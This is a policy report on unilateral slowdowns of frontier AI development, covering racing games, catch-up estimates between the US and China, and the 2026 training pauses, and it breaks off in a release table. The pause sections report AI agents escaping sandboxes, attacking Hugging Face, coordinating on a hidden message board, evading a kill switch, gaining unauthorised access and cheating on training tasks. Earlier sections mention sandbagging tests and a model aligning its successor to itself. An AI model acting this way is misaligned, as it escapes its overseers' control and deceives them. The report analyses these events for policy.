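# Unilateral limits on building successor AI models, and the problem of defection by other developers and states

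## What is a limit on successor models, and what counts as defection?

A limit on successor models is a rule that makes an AI developer build new generations of its models more slowly. A generation is a new model that is clearly more capable than the last and that the developer can use to help build the next. A company can adopt such a limit for itself, or a government can impose one on the companies under its law. The limit is unilateral if whoever adopts it does not wait for rivals to do the same. The standing objection to unilateral limits is that rivals will keep building and take the lead.

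Leading developers began to discuss such limits openly in 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting a model to act as its makers intend. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers that build them, including both of these companies.

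### How AI models help to build their successors

Building a frontier model requires writing a lot of code and running many experiments, and AI systems now do much of both. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its codebase until early 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. By then, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

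Experiments show a similar change. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The best average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another trial, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

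OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records that by mid-August 2026, agents at the company were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still set the research priorities, so the work was only partly automated. If a model designed and trained its own successor entirely on its own, that would be recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

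### Why anyone would want to slow this down

Once AI produces code faster than engineers can check it, human review sets the pace of the whole process. Anthropic has already reached this bottleneck. A company can relieve it by having AI check code too, and Anthropic does some of this. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change, and the company found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a model that reviews the work of a similar model may share its blind spots, and then people lose the independent check that review was supposed to provide.

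Models could also pass faults on to their successors. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a more specific risk, that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage the research it is assisting or align the next model to itself instead of to people. Both are forecasts about systems stronger than today's, and neither text reports an observed case of a model passing misalignment to its successor.

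Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if development runs twice as fast, each model is at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it before its replacement arrives. The usual reply, which they also set out, is that safety research needs capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown delays safety progress as well as the risks. This implies that a month of delay is more useful at some points than at others. The AI Futures Project agrees, and would rather slow development late, when stronger models can help with the safety work, than early.

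### A pause, a slower pace and a required interval

A rate cap limits how often developers build new generations of models. One form is a pause, which sets the rate to zero for a time. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their compute (the processing power of their chips) to run existing models for customers. Even then, a company could stockpile training data for later, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 covered only one type of training on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued.

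A slower pace lets development continue with fewer resources. In the same proposals, a company would devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The company must publish its safety results because an auditor can hardly tell safety research from capability research, and a company gains little from a capability advance that it has to share with every competitor. The proposals still assume that the safety work will leak some capability progress, equal to another 5% of compute.

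A required interval delays the use of each generation of models in building the next. The AI Futures Project's version would let only models that finished training at least nine months earlier assist AI research. A model that finished in January could not help its makers with that research before October, though customers could use it in the meantime. The rule constrains developers most when models improve quickly, because a nine-month-old assistant is then far behind a new one. This weakens the feedback from each model to the next when it would otherwise be strongest. If models improve slowly, the older assistant is nearly as good, so people who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development much should have little objection to the rule.

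All of these need some way to tell when a model is "clearly more capable" than its predecessor. Developers could obscure the difference by making many small updates or by training a model to underperform on the tests.

### Who sets the limit, and who might ignore it

A company can adopt or drop its own limit quickly. A state's limit takes longer to arrange but covers every developer in its territory, so domestic competitors no longer have to trust one another to comply. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a slowdown almost immediately, using auditors with access to the companies' internal systems, though some measures may need an act of Congress. Such a cap would still be unilateral with respect to China.

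Companies, rather than government laboratories, build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* attributes over 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry, and counts 59 from the United States and 35 from China. As of December 2026, the leading US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also competing. The strongest Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are some months behind and are known for open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters of these models, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with over $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

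Defection means building faster than a cap allows, and it can happen in three ways. The first is to leave openly. Rivals then know that the developer has left and can speed up too. That prospect deters developers from leaving, but it also means that one exit from a voluntary scheme may send everyone back to racing. A party can leave in good faith. For example, the AI Futures Project's own plan has the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent.

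A developer can also cheat secretly by claiming to comply while it trains the next model. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are already the least transparent, with their makers withholding details such as training code and training time.

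A developer may also never have agreed to the limit. Amodei argued in his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". This is defection only in a loose sense, because no one has broken a promise. It has the same effect on the lead, but the remedies differ because there is no agreement to invoke or membership to withdraw.

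Catching up is harder to classify. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models restraint between two firms in which the leader waits while the follower runs at full speed until it draws level. The follower's sprint would not breach a cap on the level of the frontier, but it would breach a cap on each developer's own rate of progress. A cap on rates also keeps developers in their existing order, which gives followers little reason to sign.

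### Two games

Whether a developer has reason to defect depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose to slow or to race without seeing the other's choice. In the tables A's payoff comes first, and higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same numbers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use at one stage of their argument:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
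|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing gives A one more point in either case, so A does better by racing whether or not it thinks B is honest. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both slowing.

The second game is the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It changes a single payoff, the reward for racing alone, from 4 to 2:

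| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing; if B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing course alone. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If that probability is p, A's average payoff is 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so A should slow when p is above one half. Inspections and credible promises can raise p. In the prisoner's dilemma, they achieve nothing unless they also change the payoffs, for example through penalties.

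The choice between the two tables depends on how much a developer gains by racing alone. Someone who thinks that the first developer of very powerful AI can dominate everyone else and keep the system under control will put that payoff at 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both assumptions. A small lead may not translate into domination, since rivals can copy or steal models, and a rushed system may escape control, in which case its developer loses along with everyone else. They also expect cooperation to bring gains of its own, and so they arrive at an assurance game.

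Katzke and Futerman reach the same game in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and give an example of how it can still produce a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and ranks the two outcomes as equally bad. The United States will build out of fear, but would stop if the 20% fell below 10%. The example leaves out whatever the United States hopes to gain by winning, which is a large omission for anyone who thinks winning would be valuable.

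If the risk is low enough, there is no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always cautious earn 59 each, while two who are always reckless each earn 68 multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Below a risk of about 13%, both do better by being reckless, so restraint would be a mistake even if they could trust each other.

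Fudenberg and Koh get a similar ordering from a richer model, in which two firms continuously adjust their speed and observe each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once frontier capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that ends all profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these thresholds, either restraint or racing can last. In one numerical example from this middle range, two equally capable firms earn 0.40 each by keeping pace with safety knowledge and about 0.345 by racing, while a firm with a slight lead that slows against a rival determined to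 race earns 0.340. These payoffs describe an assurance game in which a firm loses rather little by slowing down when its rival does not.

The prisoner's dilemma hardly appears in this model as long as each firm can see what the other is doing, because no firm can race alone for long before its rival notices and races too. The dilemma returns when firms can hide their newest models, since a firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if that delay is short enough. Which table applies therefore depends on secrecy as well as on how dangerous AI is.

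The two sides may also disagree about the payoffs in the table. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the risk they perceive. Suppose A believes the payoff for racing alone is 4, and B believes it is 2. A races whatever B does. If B understands this, it races too, because it prefers 1 to 0, even though it would have held back if it had expected A to do the same.

Developers' own statements don't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, which is how a player of the assurance game would behave. But a player of the prisoner's dilemma also has reason to make that announcement, since it gains most when the others slow down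 and it does not. The others can tell whether the announcement was sincere only after they have slowed down and can check whether the developer that made it has too.

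## How fast would rivals catch up with a developer that slows down?

A developer that slows down alone loses little if its rivals need years to catch up, but a great deal if they need only weeks. That time depends on the developer's lead, how much it slows down, and how much of its rivals' progress comes from copying its work. The lead is the time a follower would need, at the leader's normal pace, to reach the leader's current capability.

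### How large the leads are

The US companies at the frontier are probably weeks apart. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, ranked Google first on October 28, 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. By November 18, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's next release, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Such rankings leave out unreleased models, so one of the three companies could be further ahead than it appears.

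The gap between the United States and China is larger, and estimates of it vary more. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two kept private so that developers could not train on them. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which also combines benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

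Newer estimates of the gap are smaller. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described tests in which K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

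K3 trailed the best US models at hacking. In the government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attacked a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5. The models were also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best US models turned an average of 20 of these into a way to run any code they liked on the target machine, while K3 managed none. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12, according to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 had caught up in some skills but not in others, and hacking matters more than web design to anyone worried about a rival's lead.

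Some published estimates give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. A developer cannot work out from these percentages how long it could pause before rivals caught up, because models that are months apart may differ by only a point or two once the best scores on a test get close to the maximum.

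Estimates of the gap also depend on whether they count unreleased models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index and Opus 4.6 scored 53, which suggests a gap of under two months. But Anthropic already had a stronger unreleased model, Mythos, in February, and counting it widens the gap to about six months. The six-month figure is more useful here because a developer builds its next model with the strongest one it has, whether or not customers can use it.

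The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capability. That range covers most of the estimates above, and six months is a fair working figure. The lead may already be growing. After new American restrictions in November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months.

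### A simple catch-up formula

A short formula shows how the lead, the slowdown and the copying interact. It is illustrative, and its results are not forecasts.

Measure progress in months of work at the leader's normal pace. The leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of that pace, so r is 0.5 at half speed and 0 in a pause. The follower normally moves as fast as the leader, but a share s of its progress is spillover, meaning that it comes from the leader's models, published research or stolen secrets. When the leader slows down, the spillover slows in proportion and the follower's own work carries on as before. Each month the follower therefore makes (1 − s) + sr months of progress while the leader makes r. The gap shrinks each month by the difference:

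(1 − s) + sr − r = (1 − s)(1 − r)

The follower catches up after L / ((1 − s)(1 − r)) months.

If a developer with a six-month lead slows to half speed, a follower that copies nothing gains half a month every month and catches up after 12 months. If 40% of the follower's progress normally comes from spillover, that part halves too, so the follower makes 0.8 months of progress each month, gains only 0.3 months on the leader, and catches up after 20 months. The table also covers a pause and a milder slowdown, with the same six-month lead.

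| Leader's pace | Follower copies nothing (s = 0) | 40% is spillover (s = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Paused (r = 0) | 6 months | 10 months |
| Half speed (r = 0.5) | 12 months | 20 months |
| 80% of normal (r = 0.8) | 30 months | 50 months |

In the right-hand column, a leader at half speed takes 20 months to make ten months' worth of progress, which gives it ten extra months to review its models. A leader at 80% speed takes 50 months to make 40 months' worth, so it also gets ten extra months, as does a leader that pauses. No matter when or how much the leader slows down, it gets L / (1 − s) extra months before the follower draws level.

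A leading US company can slow down very little before its domestic rivals catch up. If it is one month ahead of a rival that copies nothing from it, the company loses its lead after two months at half speed. A country with a six-month lead can slow down much more.

The formula assumes that the follower's normal pace equals the leader's. That can't have been true all along, since the gap between the United States and China has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. It also assumes that both developers would keep a steady pace if nobody slowed down, which becomes doubtful once AI does much of the research.

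The assumption about copying is also doubtful. A leader that pauses still has its existing models on sale, and a follower six months behind can keep learning from them. Suppose instead that spillover shrinks with the gap, giving 0.4 months of progress a month to a follower six months behind, 0.2 to one three months behind, and none to one that has caught up. A leader that pauses then loses its lead in a little under eight months instead of ten. At half speed it keeps the lead for about 24 months instead of 20, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If more than half of the follower's normal progress came from copying, it would never catch a leader at half speed, because its own work would advance more slowly than the leader's.

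### What followers take from leaders

The best-documented form of spillover is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for the answer to a hard question once and can reuse it as often as they like.

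Distillation has since grown much larger in scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, which would show a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The number of exchanges measures effort, but not how much Moonshot gained from them.

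People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up, and each side has an interest in its own answer. A US official told Reuters that the government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

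By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, which offers a rough test of how much Chinese developers relied on them. The Chinese company Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed the safeguards. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad took effect only on November 19, so it can't explain much of the original delay, although it may push the release into 2027. A delay of a month or two is decent evidence that Z.ai was relying on American models for something.

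It's weaker evidence that Z.ai relied on them for most of its progress. In the same week, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times as large. Computing power may also matter more than copying. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. That would at least halve its pace, even if it could still copy as much as before.

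Rivals can also benefit from a developer's model without distilling it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that Chinese developers use American models as research tools, including to speed up their own AI development. Safeguards that stop a company from collecting millions of answers won't necessarily stop its engineers from using Claude to write code.

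Published research spreads even more freely. The AI Futures Project counts algorithms discovered in America among the main sources of Chinese progress. American developers can learn from Chinese work too. Moonshot planned to release K3 as an open-weight model, so an American company that had paused could study it in detail. If a follower overtook a leader that had slowed down, the former leader would start copying the follower, which would help limit how far it fell behind.

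A state that steals the files of a finished model closes its whole gap with the leader at once, so the formula's monthly share doesn't account for theft. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against state intelligence services. Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, most easily when they move between companies in the same country. Neither the Project's estimate nor Anthropic's separates out how much rivals gain that way.

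### Would a slower United States slow China?

The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped altogether. Under the formula, this estimate implies that a third of Chinese progress comes from the United States if the American lead is eight months, and two thirds if it is four months.

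Anthropic's paper implies a similarly wide range. It says the United States could build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and China's irregular access to American chips. If the lead was six months in mid-2026 and grew to that size over two years, Chinese developers would be advancing at between a quarter and three quarters of the American pace. The estimate combines the effects of restricting copying and computing power, and it comes from a company that would benefit commercially from both measures.

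A slowdown would hold back Chinese developers that learn from American models much more if it covered the whole country than if it covered one company. Constantin reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, the Chinese developer Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If Anthropic alone slowed down, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's new models, so the slowdown would barely affect them. A cap on all American companies would remove those substitutes too.

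Anthropic credits Chinese developers with world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, and sees their shortage of computing power as the main constraint. K3's results in the hacking tests may give some idea of how far they could get without American models. K3 took over the whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable US models did so in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker in these tests. That would make sense if the safeguards on the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, because Moonshot would then have few answers to copy. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. If the distillation explanation is right, a Chinese developer with little to copy is well behind the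 frontier but still improving.

Copying may also be a poor way to take the lead. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The closer a follower gets to a paused leader, the more of the remaining work it has to do itself.

So the Project is probably right that China would slow down somewhat, but a year looks like the longest it would take to catch up after a full American stop. With a six-month lead and half of Chinese progress coming from spillover, the simple formula gives 12 months. If Chinese developers could keep learning from models American companies had already released, the alternative version gives a little over eight months. The size of the lead matters at least as much as the amount of copying. If Fedasiuk is right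 that the lead is only a couple of weeks, China would catch up in about a month, even with half of its progress coming from spillover.

A leader that slows down can keep its lead for longer by restricting copying. In the earlier case of a six-month lead, a leader at half speed and a spillover share of 40%, a follower that could copy nothing would move at 0.6 of the normal pace. It would close the gap by only a tenth of a month each month, so it would need 60 months to catch up instead of 20. No real safeguard is that good, as Moonshot's switch to other models shows, but even partial success would delay the follower. The AI Futures Project argues that a company that races ahead with weak security may lose its best model to Chinese theft soon after finishing it, whereas one that slows down could end up with a larger lead, but only if it uses the time to improve its security.

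### When AI does the research

The assumption of a steady pace may not hold much longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

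If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month lead means the leader's model can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower's can. If AI-run research halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the same six-month lead would mean tasks ten times as long. This matters if a large enough gap in capability gives the leader a decisive advantage, for example in hacking or weapons research.

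The lead could also grow over time if each developer's pace depends on the model it already has. Suppose the leader's AI lets it do two months of today's research every month, and the follower's weaker AI lets it do a month and a half. Without a cap, a lead of six months' progress grows to 12 within a year. If the leader pauses, the follower makes up the six months in four, or sooner if its research speeds up along the way. A pause would then set the leader back more than the simple formula implies, because its lead stops growing and the follower closes the gap faster. Once ahead, the follower would start to widen its own lead.

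The effect may be weaker for several reasons. A model that handles tasks three times as long doesn't make a whole company three times as fast. Anthropic argues that algorithmic progress depends on computing power, because more of it lets researchers run more experiments. If that's right, a follower with few chips would gain less from a model that is good at AI research, even if that model matched the leader's. Followers can also use the leader's released models in their own research, so their disadvantage is smaller than the gap between their own models and the leader's. The disadvantage grows if the leader keeps its best model in-house.

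### Customers, investors and staff

The calculations so far assume that a developer that slows down could return to its old pace at any time. It might not be able to if its customers, investors or staff had left in the meantime.

A company that slows its research can keep selling its existing models. Shifting computing power from research to customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes, could even raise revenue for a while. But those models become harder to sell as they age. Anthropic regards capability as a main driver of which models people adopt, and customers have alternatives. Axios reported that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until a month earlier. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks, which was too short to test whether customers would leave.

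A national cap would put less pressure on each company than slowing down alone, because its closest American competitors would have to slow down too. Customers would then have to go abroad for a better model, which many businesses seem reluctant to do. According to Anthropic, businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones. They might become less reluctant if the Chinese models were clearly better.

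Investors can react to a slowdown faster than customers. According to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors who pay that much are betting on growth, and they may be just as quick to sell shares in a company that announces it will hold back. The company would then find it harder to pay for the chips it needs to resume at full speed.

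It's less clear what staff would do. Anthropic expects the best researchers to keep going wherever people are building frontier AI. But in 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. Some of them might prefer to work for a company that slows down. However, the letter is about a shared effort, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to staying with an employer that falls behind by slowing down alone. If a researcher leaves for a faster rival, the slower company loses their work, and the rival gains both their work and their knowledge.

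## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if that couldn't happen quickly. No laboratory stopped, and within two months Google announced that it was training Gemini. In July Musk announced his AI company, xAI.

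In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training without an agreement to do so. Models from both companies had got into other organisations' computers, and the companies wanted to fix their security before resuming.

### OpenAI's first pause

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), thousands of them had escaped and hundreds had joined the attack. The agents had been cooperating for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

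OpenAI gave its own account on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. According to Kahn, that halt began in late July.

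A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards high scores, which can make the model much more capable. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for two older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. Halting reinforcement learning therefore delays an important part of training, even if pretraining continues.

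A second trigger came on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. A model is at the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. According to Forlini, OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at this point. OpenAI suspended all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and told the White House it would delay the release.

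Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. The two-week halt was over by August 18, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and it gave no start date. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research.

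OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding the cost of the delay. The new monitoring may end up costing more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If all of OpenAI's research computing were used to run monitored models, the same chips would do a sixth less work, a loss of two months a year. The real loss must be smaller, because monitoring covers only part of the work, but it will continue for as long as the monitoring does.

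### Anthropic's partial pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. After a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, it later reported a total of four. An outside contractor had mistakenly left its test environment open to the internet, so the models hadn't broken out, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

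Anthropic disclosed its response on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. It had also paused, for several weeks, reinforcement learning on those models in higher-risk environments (sets of tasks with rules for scoring them), while lower-risk training continued.

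Anthropic used the time to build an automated detector for attempts to escape or probe a test environment. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed with a version of this detector in place. Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending human review or a better detector.

The company did not say how much the summer pause cost, but the pause seems to have interrupted less of its ordinary work than measures it took earlier in the year, before any of these incidents came to light. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

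In August, Anthropic's public position was that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. It said so in a 186-page risk report published days before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's own partial pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it probably began by the middle of the month. This means Anthropic was arguing against a full pause at about the time it was carrying out a partial one. The two positions are compatible, but competitors who relied on the risk report would not have known that Anthropic had slowed down.

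### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's new controls failed within five weeks of their announcement. On September 20, a model in training was doing a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of web address lookups and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

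OpenAI paused more of its work this time. It ended the affected training run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to the company's report as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause didn't extend to less capable models. Before restarting, OpenAI required proof that it had closed the gap and further attempts to break the system.

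OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, now without any internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents had also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

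During the pause, OpenAI proposed a more lasting restriction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Each run would then have to wait for a review, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote on November 30 that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief reports. They were arguing for safety rules that would bind every leading developer, and that case is stronger if pausing alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

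### The pauses and the release calendar

The table sets the pauses beside some of the main releases and rankings of the same months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers the attack on Hugging Face |
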